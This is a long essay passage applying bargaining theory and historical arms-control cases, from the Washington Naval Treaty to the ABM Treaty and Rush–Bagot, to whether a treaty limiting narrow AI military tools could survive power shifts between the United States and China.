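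Japan's naval planners had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage. They believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack them would need to be about one and a half times as large as theirs, and that 60 percent left them just short of safety. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60 percent anyway because he thought Japan would fall much further behind in an unrestricted race against American industry. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their possessions in the western Pacific. The treaty therefore gave Japan, the weaker state, more than it could expect without an agreement.

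The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the naval powers began competing in cruisers. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this, but one in London in 1930 succeeded by extending the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan was allowed about 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. A tool-only treaty could have the same problem, with states putting their effort into whatever it permits.

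The London treaty caused a political crisis in Japan. Naval officers who opposed it accused the government of overriding the emperor's authority over the armed forces. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the following year. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in 1932. Over the next two years the navy minister forced the leading supporters of the treaties into retirement. When preparatory talks for a new conference began in 1934, Japan demanded the same total limit as the United States and Britain, and both countries refused. On December 29, 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. Both treaties expired at the end of 1936.

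Japan began building the battleship *Yamato* in 1937. At about 64,000 tons, she was nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed. Japanese planners hoped that better ships would make up for smaller numbers, and that the Americans would be reluctant to build anything too wide for the Panama Canal. But Congress approved a 20 percent increase in the American fleet in 1938. In July 1940, after the fall of France, it approved a further increase of about 70 percent, including 18 aircraft carriers. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to be about 70 percent as large as the American one at the end of 1941, 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944.

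The loss of oil imports gave Japan even less time to act. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, responded by freezing Japan's assets and cutting off the supply. Britain and the Dutch government in exile joined in. Japan had enough oil in storage for perhaps two years. Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, argued that Japan was growing weaker while its enemies grew stronger. He would vouch for the first two years of a war but not for what came after. Japan attacked that December.

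Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 is a good example of preventive reasoning, and its leaders could measure their window for acting in months. It also shows that poor odds may not deter a state that is falling behind. Japan's leaders doubted they could win a long war, but they thought the American terms, which included leaving China, were worse. However, the naval treaties had expired almost five years earlier, so this window cannot explain why Japan left them.

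An earlier shift in power may help explain Japan's withdrawal from the naval treaties. For years the United States had built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, while Japan had built close to its limits. Japan's navy was therefore stronger than 60 percent of America's. In March 1934 Congress authorised the navy to build up to full treaty strength, which meant Japan's relative position was about to get worse without any American violation. A lagging state under a tool-only treaty would face a similar situation.

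But leaving was a poor answer to that problem, because it could not stop the Americans from building and it removed the only limit on how much they built. Katō's reasoning from 1922 was still sound in 1934, but the men who accepted it had lost control of the navy. Domestic politics and ideology therefore seem to explain the withdrawal better than the balance of power does, although the American building programme probably helped the treaties' opponents. The large shift in power came mostly after the collapse, and partly because of it. Disputes over compliance mattered less, since some Japanese cruisers were heavier than the rules allowed but no government left for that reason.

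An analyst applying Powell's test in 1934 would probably have expected Japan to stay, since the test leaves out domestic politics.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Japan was the weaker party to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and it later withdrew even though it had gotten a good bargain. The United States was the stronger party when it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

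The treaty grew out of a worry that defences against nuclear missiles would start a new arms race. *No Losers*, Perkovich's paper on the future of nuclear arms control, quotes a secret letter that President Lyndon Johnson sent to Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in January 1967. Johnson wrote that he was under pressure to build missile defences and also more weapons to get through Soviet ones. He warned that if he gave in, Moscow would feel compelled to do the same, and both countries would spend enormous sums without becoming safer. In 1972 the two governments agreed not to defend their whole territories against long-range missiles. Each could still defend two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one site.

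The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Perkovich notes that the Soviet Union later corrected the violation. The treaty survived this breach while its two members were still roughly equal in nuclear strength.

The treaty also lasted a decade after the Soviet collapse. Leeds and Savun point out that the new Russian government promised in 1991 to honour the Soviet Union's international agreements. Russia's economy then shrank by roughly 40 percent over the 1990s, and its conventional forces decayed. President Bill Clinton's administration stayed in the treaty and spent years discussing with Moscow which defences it allowed. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

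Russia was complying at the time. According to Perkovich, American officials wanted to be free to build defences against missiles from Iran, North Korea and other hostile states. He also blames an attachment to the idea of a world where defence dominates, though physics and economics favour the attacker.

Russia's first response was mild. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. In May 2002, during the notice period, he signed a new treaty with Bush that limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to eliminate land-based missiles with multiple warheads. But START II had never come into force, so Russia was not giving up much.

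Russia's stronger response came much later, in 2018, when Putin announced weapons meant to get past American defences, including a hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. He presented them as an answer to the American withdrawal. By then the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that could defend its territory against long-range missiles, far too few to stop a large Russian attack.

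The shift in power let the United States leave with few consequences, but it doesn't explain the timing, because Russia was already weak in 1995 and the treaty held. Afterwards, the American view of the threat changed, especially once North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and then the White House changed parties. Ideology, domestic politics and the danger from countries outside the treaty explain the decision better than any plan to exploit Russia's decline. Still, it is hard to imagine the United States leaving so casually when the Soviet Union was at its strongest. Perkovich reports that many foreign observers similarly concluded that the United States believes it is powerful enough to abandon agreements without serious consequences, as it later did with the Iran nuclear deal.

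Russia's restraint also fits the bargaining model. A war with the United States would have destroyed nearly everything the two countries could have divided between them. A few dozen interceptors could do little against thousands of Russian warheads, so the withdrawal itself shifted power only slightly. The case is therefore weak evidence about how a nuclear power would behave if it expected to lose its ability to retaliate.

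A state that has fallen behind can also cheat quietly. Perkovich argues that if the military balance shifts against a party after it signs an agreement, that party will become interested in cheating or withdrawing unless the others help restore the balance. He suggests that Russia may have come to see the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty this way. The 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and Russia deployed a forbidden missile rather than leave openly. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them, and that cheating may seem less risky to governments without competing parties or a free press.

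### An agreement that outlived a large shift

In 1817, two years after the end of a war between them, Britain and the United States agreed to keep almost all their warships off the Great Lakes and Lake Champlain. Under the Rush–Bagot Agreement, each could keep four small vessels there, with one cannon apiece, and either could leave with six months' notice. Britain was then the world's leading naval power. The agreement is still in force, even though by the end of the century the American economy was much larger than the British one and Britain had little hope of defending Canada against a determined invasion.

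The Rush-Bagot Agreement, which limited warships on the Great Lakes, nearly ended once. In late 1864, after Confederate raiders based in Canada had attacked a town in Vermont, the United States gave notice that it would withdraw, but it reversed that decision before the six-month notice period ended. Neither country kept strictly to the limits. In 1843 the United States launched an iron warship on the lakes several times the permitted size, and during the Second World War the two sides reinterpreted the rules so that shipyards on the lakes could build naval vessels.

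The shift was very large, but it took most of a century, so Britain had time to adjust on other matters. In 1901 it gave up its right to an equal say over any canal across Central America, and in 1903 its representative on a tribunal sided with the Americans over most of Alaska's disputed border with Canada. The wider relationship changed as relative power did, while the agreement on the lakes stayed in place. Bargaining theory expects this kind of peaceful revision when power shifts slowly, and the case also fits Werner and Yuen's argument that keeping the terms right can matter more than enforcing them.

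Other explanations are at least as plausible. The two countries traded heavily, and the growth of the German navy gave Britain a strong reason to want American friendship. Neither side gave up much under the agreement, either. The United States had no great need for a fleet on the lakes, since if war had come it could have invaded Canada by land and built warships fairly quickly.

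## How to estimate how far narrow AI tools shift power

Powell's test requires an estimate of how much the leader's position will improve and by when, and nobody has measured this for AI tools. Researchers have measured how well recent models break into networks, how fast models are improving, and how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Turning those figures into odds of winning a war requires further assumptions, some of which are little more than guesses.

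Nearly all the measurements come from general-purpose models, so they are only indirect evidence of what narrow tools could do. A narrow system can be superb at one task, as chess programs are, but breaking into a network takes planning and improvisation, and a tool without general abilities may be worse at it. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, states would keep whatever abilities their models had reached by the time they signed. Progress after that would probably be slower than it is now.

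### Cyber operations

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. As recently as April, AISI had found that the best model got through an easier network in only three of ten attempts.

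Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The missing safeguards matter less here than the missing security team, because a government using its own models would switch off the safeguards too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware and found that it solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" class.

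A state that could do this to a rival's armed forces might shut down radars, delay supplies and cut off commanders in the first days of a war. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon thinks that if just one side could find all the flaws in its own systems while disabling the other's, its conventional forces would become much more effective, at least for a while. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides had similar tools, neither could be sure that its own systems would work in a war, and that might make starting one look riskier.

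The other side can respond quickly, because the software that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for a defender. But publishing a fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes a case from October 2026 on its page *Open-weight models*, in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Armed forces also run old equipment that is harder to update than a browser. A lead in cyber tools therefore consists of short advantages, each lasting weeks or months, and the leader has to keep finding new ones. Such a lead is most useful to a state that attacks by surprise.

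### Codebreaking

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, working separately, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and have not published their methods. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that they named no algorithm and that official warnings differed. The National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a joint statement, it and two other federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat.

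Other governments now know that some encryption in current use is weak and that American officials have been told more about it than they have. A lagging state would often be in this position under a tool-only treaty. A leading state that could read its rival's messages would learn where the rival's forces were and how much the rival would concede in negotiations. American codebreakers gave their navy this sort of advantage before the Battle of Midway in 1942.

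Switching to different encryption removes most of the advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI say the newer "post-quantum" standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. A whole government would probably take longer than two technology companies, and switching does not protect messages the other side has already recorded. For the few links that matter most, such as those carrying orders to nuclear forces, Fearon suggests adding printed tables of random codes that sender and receiver share in advance.

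A codebreaking tool could shift power suddenly, but the shift would last only until the lagging state stopped using the weak system. The leading state could prolong it by years if it kept its discovery secret.

### Targeting, missile defence and production

Better software for combining satellite, radar and sonar data could help a state find ships, launchers and air bases and hit them faster. Fearon's example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the western Pacific, which are already vulnerable to missiles. The defender can spread its forces out and put missiles on submarines, bombers and trucks. The new equipment and training this requires take years, so a sudden improvement in targeting could give the leading state a fairly long advantage. Fearon expects better targeting to favour defenders eventually, because an attacker has to cross open ground to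 take territory.

Missile defence changes power more slowly. Software could improve tracking and guidance, but the state would still have to build interceptors, radars and satellites, and its rivals would see many of them. Fearon thinks its rivals would have the easier task. They could add decoys or build missiles that change course unpredictably. They could also avoid the defences with undersea drones like Russia's, or with small nuclear devices that agents smuggle into the country and hide.

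The largest effect of AI on military power may come through weapons production. Fearon suggests that a state could gain more by using AI to make its arms industry radically more efficient than by using it to come up with better ideas for weapons. An AI materials tool might propose a better battery in an afternoon, but somebody still has to build the factory, redesign drones around the battery and train people to use them. Those steps depend on thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests, and Fearon doubts that AI can do much about those conflicts.

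A production lead would therefore grow slowly, but a rival would find it hard to match because it would have to rebuild its own industry. For a treaty meant to last decades, such a lead is probably a bigger worry than hacking, though its slow growth would give the two governments more time to renegotiate.

### How far behind the lagging state would be

The leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, while the leading closed models, whose weights companies keep private, are American. The gap between them is therefore a rough guide to how far China lags behind the United States. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were two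 to six months behind at launch.

Other measures give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the skill that matters most here. *How far behind are open models?* put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can train models for questions they have seen, so the secret tests may be the better guide. These figures exclude unreleased models, which companies or governments in either country could have.

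The effect of a lag depends on how fast the tools improve. METR, a research nonprofit, measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

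Suppose that the leader's best tool can do 24-hour tasks when the treaty begins, that the length of tasks tools can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, and that the lagging state stays six months behind. Six months is 1.67 doublings (6/3.6), so the leader's tool can always do tasks about 3.2 times as long as the lagging state's tool can (2 to the power 1.67).

| | Leader's tool | Lagging state's tool | Ratio | Gap |
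|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 24 hours | 8 hours | 3.2 | 16 hours |
| After one year | 242 hours | 76 hours | 3.2 | 166 hours |
| After two years | 2,440 hours | 770 hours | 3.2 | 1,670 hours |

The ratio stays the same, but after two years the gap is about a hundred times as large. Whether power has shifted depends on whether the ratio or the gap determines who would win a war.

The ratio seems the better guide when the two sides' tools work against each other, with one looking for flaws and the other repairing them. In that case, a steady lag produces no power shift. The leader is stronger from the start, the treaty's terms can reflect that, and the lagging state gains no new reason to leave later.

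The gap, or simply the leader's own level, matters more when the tools work against a target that does not improve. For example, the lagging state may have a few dozen submarines and mobile launchers that it cannot replace quickly. If the leader's tools find more of them every year, improving its own tools just as fast does little to protect the lagging state's forces.

Some abilities are also all-or-nothing. A tool either breaks a particular code or it doesn't, and once both sides can break it, further progress adds nothing. So the leader has each new ability to itself for six months, which is long enough to read a rival's messages and plan an attack, but far too short to build a missile defence.

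The same six-month lag matters more when progress is faster. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time for cyber tasks at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. For a state six months behind, the ratio would be 1.7 at the first rate and 2.4 at the second. If the doubling time for narrow tools were a year, the ratio would be 1.4.

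These ratios are more robust than they look. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. A change of that size would put the ratio in the example between about 2.9 and 3.6. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that error affected both sides' tools equally, it would cancel out of the ratio, but the gap would be wrong by the same factor.

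The lag may not stay steady. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind on METR's tasks, which meant a ratio of 1.74. It also estimated that open models were doubling every 3.9 months and closed ones every 5.5 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, and power would shift towards the lagging state.

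The leader could instead pull away if its tools helped build better tools. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this is already happening. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI abilities are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate well. A rival government trying to forecast the leader's growth would have the same difficulty.

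Computing power could widen the gap as well. A state with three times as many chips as its rival can run three times as many copies of the same tool and search more of the rival's systems at once. If both states' stocks of chips grew at the same rate, the ratio would also stay at three to one while the gap widened.

### How nuclear weapons limit the shift

The United States and China, the most likely leader and lagging state, both have nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, in which each state can destroy the other's cities without first defeating its army. His definition of AI includes superintelligence, so if he is right, narrow tools should be even less likely to end that vulnerability.

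A state could escape this condition only with an attack that destroyed all the other side's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The attack would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. If an attack needed 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, it would succeed only about 37 percent of the time.

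Hacking the other side's command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Meanwhile the target could disconnect more of its systems, add decoys and find new hiding places. Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries worried about submarine-hunting AI could keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Baikal in Russia or Superior in North America. (The second would need a very generous reading of the Rush–Bagot Agreement.)

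Fearon compares a war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. By this reasoning, even if the leader's economy and conventional forces grew enormously, it could gain little more from a nuclear rival on matters the rival considers vital.

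Nuclear weapons give weaker protection to interests that are less than vital. Fearon accepts that the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory from a nuclear power, or larger territory from a state without nuclear weapons. He points to Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, reach a similar conclusion about proxy wars. If the United States fell behind in AI, they think it could still defend its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

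Goldstein and Salib are less sure than Fearon that deterrence will last. They discuss a prediction by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that superintelligent systems could locate a rival's nuclear weapons with advanced sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They think he could be right, but they also give reasons for doubt: nuclear weapons are a fairly simple technology, the weapons themselves are not connected to networks, and seawater limits how far the sound of a submarine's engine carries.

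They worry mainly about what a state might do if it believed its weapons were becoming vulnerable. It could give more officers the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling the order. It could also threaten to cause a nuclear winter by setting off a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which no missile defence could stop. All of these would preserve deterrence but raise the risk of accidental war. Powell's test does not include that risk, but it could also end a treaty.

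In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) considers AI systems built for specific tasks, so his assessment is more relevant to narrow tools. He argues that the danger depends mainly on how confident states are that they could still retaliate after an attack, because confident states have less reason to take risks with automation in their nuclear forces. He says the evidence is still thin, since armed forces have barely begun to use modern AI in this area. He also expects people to overrate a new technology at first and sometimes underrate it later, so a government's estimate of the shift could be too high or too low.

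Fearon's argument seems strongest for large, dispersed arsenals. It is weaker for a small one, because a partly successful first strike and leaky defences can combine to let very few warheads through. If a state has 300 warheads, the leader's first strike destroys 90 percent of them, and the leader's defences stop 80 percent of the rest, six would get through. If better tools raised those figures to 97 and 90 percent, about one would. Even if the threatened state then tripled its arsenal, it could count on only about three getting through. But even one or two warheads on large cities would probably deter most governments, and the leader could never be sure of the percentages beforehand.

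Narrow tools could therefore give a state a decisive strategic advantage in principle, but this is unlikely against a major nuclear power that keeps improving its forces. The leading state would need large gains in targeting, missile defence and production together, before the other side could respond. Against a state without nuclear weapons, superiority in conventional forces and cyber operations might be enough.

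### Running the estimates through the test

To estimate the leader's future chance of winning, we need to specify how its advantage in tools affects that chance. One simple way is to use odds. A leader with a 60 percent chance of winning has odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose that when its advantage in tools grows by a factor of *g*, its odds are multiplied by *g* to the power *w*, where *w* is the weight of tools in deciding the outcome. To double the odds, the advantage must then grow a thousandfold if *w* is 0.1, sixteenfold if *w* is 0.25, and fourfold if *w* is 0.5.

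Nobody knows the right weight. It should be close to zero for a war of survival between nuclear states and might be highest for a race to general AI, where coding tools contribute directly.

If the ratio of tools stays at 3.2, *g* is 1 and the odds don't change. A pessimistic case reverses Mozilla's estimates, so that for five years the leader's tools double every 3.9 months and the lagging state's every 5.5 months. The leader's advantage then grows by a factor of about 22, and its chance of winning rises from 60 percent to between 67 and 88 percent, depending on which of the three weights is right. The table compares five-year forecasts like this one with the level at which no deal can hold under Powell's test, assuming governments discount the future by 1 percent a year.

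| Conflict | Share destroyed | Leader's chance now | Chance in five years | No deal above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War of survival between nuclear states | 90% | 60% | About 60% | No such level |
| Limited war over marginal territory | 10% | 60% | 67–88% | 75% |
| The same, but more destructive | 20% | 60% | 67–88% | 89% |
| War against a non-nuclear state | 10% | 80% | 85–95% | 96% |
| Race, by a state that dismisses the danger | 2% | 60% | 67–88% | 65% |
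| Race, by a state that takes it seriously | 30% | 60% | 67–88% | No such level |

The treaty is safest in the war of survival, and it would stay safe there even if the forecast in that row were far too low. The race is the case most sensitive to what governments believe. A state that expects racing to destroy 2 percent of the benefits would leave the treaty under any of the three weights, while one that expects 30 percent would stay under all of them.

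The result for a non-nuclear state looks surprisingly good only because such a state starts with little chance of winning. It also depends on a later war destroying 10 percent of the benefits. If better tools let the leader win while destroying only 2 percent, the limit would fall from 96 to 88 percent, and the deal would fail at the two higher weights.

Narrow tools probably wouldn't sustain growth at those rates for five years. If both doubling times were twice as long, the leader's advantage would grow by a factor of 4.7 and its chance would reach 64 to 77 percent instead of 67 to 88 percent. The limited war over marginal territory would then break the deal only under the highest weight. The race would still break it under the two higher weights if the lagging state dismissed the danger.

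A decisive strategic advantage needs a separate calculation, because it would let the leader win a later war with little destruction. Take two nuclear states whose war today would destroy half of everything, with the leader again having a 60 percent chance of winning. Suppose there is some chance that within five years the leader will be certain to win a war that destroys only 2 percent, and that otherwise nothing will change. The lagging state would have reason to fight now only if it thought that chance was above about 80 percent. If a war today would destroy 90 percent, the lagging state would have no reason to fight even if the leader were certain to gain this advantage.

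## What bargaining and inspection can do when the leader controls its own growth

A government can decide how many chips its armed forces buy and which tools its laboratories build, and it can bargain over those decisions. Powell's test leaves this out because it treats the shift in power as outside the leader's control. If the leader's growing power is about to provoke a war or a race that would hurt it more than the added power would help, it has good reason to grow less.

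### Why a leader might limit itself

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states would not simply bargain over their future power. In the standard model, two states divide a territory in each of two periods, and the odds of winning a war change between the periods for reasons neither state can affect. Chadefaux lets the states divide military capabilities as well as territory in each offer, and the division of capabilities determines each side's chance of winning in the next period. With that change, rational states never fight in the model, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

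The running example shows why. A jump from 60 to 75 percent in the leader's chance of winning led to a war worth 54 to the leader and 36 to the lagging state. Suppose the leader instead gives up enough missiles or chips to hold its chance at 71 percent. It can then credibly offer the lagging state up to 36.7, which is more than the 36 from war, so the lagging state has no reason to fight. The leader gives up 4 of the 15 percentage points it would have gained, and it can keep as much as 64 of the 100, which is 10 more than it would get from a war.

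Giving up capabilities works where a promise fails because it limits what the leader can do later. The lagging state only has to believe that the leader will lack the missiles next year, not that it will be generous.

Chadefaux finds many cases of this. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's so that Britain would not feel it had to attack. The United States seems to have done something similar under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It had the fastest-growing navy, and it scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

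The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 is a closer parallel to an AI treaty, because coal and steel, like AI tools, have civilian as well as military uses. Its members put both industries under a High Authority that could monitor production and fine offenders. West Germany's economy could keep growing, and France would get early warning if that growth turned into rearmament. But West Germany was a defeated country that the Allies still partly controlled, so its consent is weak evidence of what an undefeated leader would accept.

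Chadefaux also argues that states hold back more often than the record shows, since many do so quietly, without signing anything. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any peaceful period could then count as evidence for it.

### Tools that bring wealth as well as power

Chadefaux's main result assumes that capabilities are useful only for war, but many AI tools also have civilian uses. For example, software that designs better batteries makes a country richer and extends the range of its drones, so a leader that gives it up loses money as well as military strength.

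Fearon (1996) studies this kind of bargain in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. In each round, one state proposes a division of territory, and the other accepts it or fights. The land each state holds after one round determines its chance of winning a war in the next. War never happens in this model if the states can divide the land as finely as they like and each small transfer changes the odds only slightly. The proposing state can then always find a demand small enough that the other does at least as well by accepting it as by fighting.

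This sort of peace can still be very bad for the weaker state, which may lose its territory in a long series of small concessions, or "salami tactics". The stronger state stops making demands only when its share of the territory has caught up with its chance of winning a war, plus the extra share the weaker state would give up to avoid the damage of fighting. Suppose the stronger state holds half of the disputed territory, has a 60 percent chance of winning, and can get 5 points more than that because the weaker state wants to avoid a war. If each further point of territory raises the stronger state's chance of winning by half a point, its demands stop when it holds 80 percent. If each raises it by a point and a half, the stronger state's chance of winning stays ahead of its share, and the weaker state ends up with nothing.

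Permission to build larger tools could take the place of territory in this model. Each year the lagging state would agree to a slightly higher limit, because no single increase would be worth leaving the treaty over. The lagging state could eventually lose everything it had signed the treaty to protect, even if the treaty lasted for decades.

A sudden change in the odds of winning can make war possible again. Fearon gives the example of two states separated by a river or a mountain range, where gaining the first piece of land on the far side brings a large military advantage. In the running example, Powell's version leads to war only if the jump in the odds exceeds about 11 points.

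Some AI tools might produce jumps of that size. Codebreaking is all-or-nothing, so two governments cannot agree to let the leader have half of a codebreaking tool. They could agree on how many copies it runs or which networks it may attack, but those limits would be very hard to check. The leader also can't fully control when such a jump happens, because it chooses how much research to fund but not what the research finds. A small, permitted training run might produce a tool that nobody had planned for in the treaty. The leader could then offer to tell its rival which codes to replace, but it would gain more in a later crisis by keeping quiet.

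Fearon's peaceful result also depends on both states being equally patient. Chadefaux drops that assumption and finds that war can return if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one. A declining state that looks far ahead wants a large concession now to protect its later position, and an impatient rising state won't make it. He suggests that the most dangerous pair is a declining autocracy and a rising democracy, since autocrats can probably plan further ahead. A tool-only treaty with the United States in front and China behind would have that pair. However, he warns that nobody can observe patience directly, so this is only a weak reason for concern.

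### Other obstacles to giving up power

Some sources of strength stay with the people who have them. A state can scrap a ship, but it can't hand over its officers' experience or make its engineers forget how they trained a model. Chadefaux replies that the state can make up for this by giving up more of its material forces. To illustrate, he treats power as

*M*ᵃ × *I*¹⁻ᵃ

where *M* stands for material capabilities, *I* for immaterial ones such as know-how, and *a* for the weight of the material ones. Suppose that the leader's know-how doubles. If the two kinds count equally, it can restore the old balance by giving up half of its material capabilities. If material capabilities have a weight of only a quarter, it must give up seven-eighths of them. His reply therefore works well for navies and less well for AI, where skill in building and using the tools may account for much of the advantage.

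A further problem is that if the United States gave up cyber tools to reassure China, it would also be weaker against Russia. Chadefaux shows, in a simple model with three states, that a state can prefer war with one neighbour to concessions that would weaken it against another. The model leaves out alliances, which might make the loss easier to bear. A treaty that limited all the main AI powers at once would reduce the problem, but many more countries would have to sign it.

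Chadefaux adds that a change of government can undo a schedule of limits, for example if the new leaders value military strength for its own sake.

### Why inspection matters

In all these models, each state can see exactly what the other has. But the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed in 2014 that when a state chooses whether to arm, preventive war requires its rival to be uncertain about that choice. If the rival could see the arming at once, it could threaten certain punishment, and the first state would not arm. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) starts from this result.

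In the running example, the leader does better by holding back than by fighting, so it would not openly build tools that raised its chance to 75 percent. It could safely build tools that raised its chance to 70 percent if it shared enough of the surplus, because that step passes Powell's test. But if the lagging state can't tell which kind of tools the leader is building, the leader might risk building the stronger ones in secret. The lagging state might also attack a leader that was holding back, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that had already stopped.

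States should therefore welcome inspectors, yet arms control agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their government win a war against the inspected state. If catching cheating requires more openness than that state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

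Their model gives a figure for the first requirement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret arms programme costs a state 1 unit a month and has a 10 percent chance of succeeding each month. Success would leave the state 40 units better off than if the deal simply ended. The deal gives the state a reward of 10 units, which it loses if anyone discovers the programme. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, a 22 percent chance each month that inspectors spot the programme is enough to deter the state. If the programme's monthly chance of success is 20 percent, the inspectors need a 62 percent chance of spotting it.

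Inspection therefore has to be much better when cheating works quickly, though it doesn't have to be perfect. The second requirement depends on what else the inspectors would see. A uranium enrichment plant is large, produces slowly and can stand apart from other military sites. If a treaty instead allowed enrichment and banned only assembling bombs, inspectors would have to visit many military bases, because a state can assemble a bomb in a small building and disguise the work as tests of ordinary explosives.

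### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test their argument on Iraq's weapons programmes after 1990, the arms talks between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to his Special Security Office. That office was responsible both for hiding the weapons programmes and for keeping Saddam alive. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed agents among the inspectors. Recordings of his meetings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. Most senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that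 Iraq had something to hide. (Iraq also planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so fear for the regime may not have been its only motive.)

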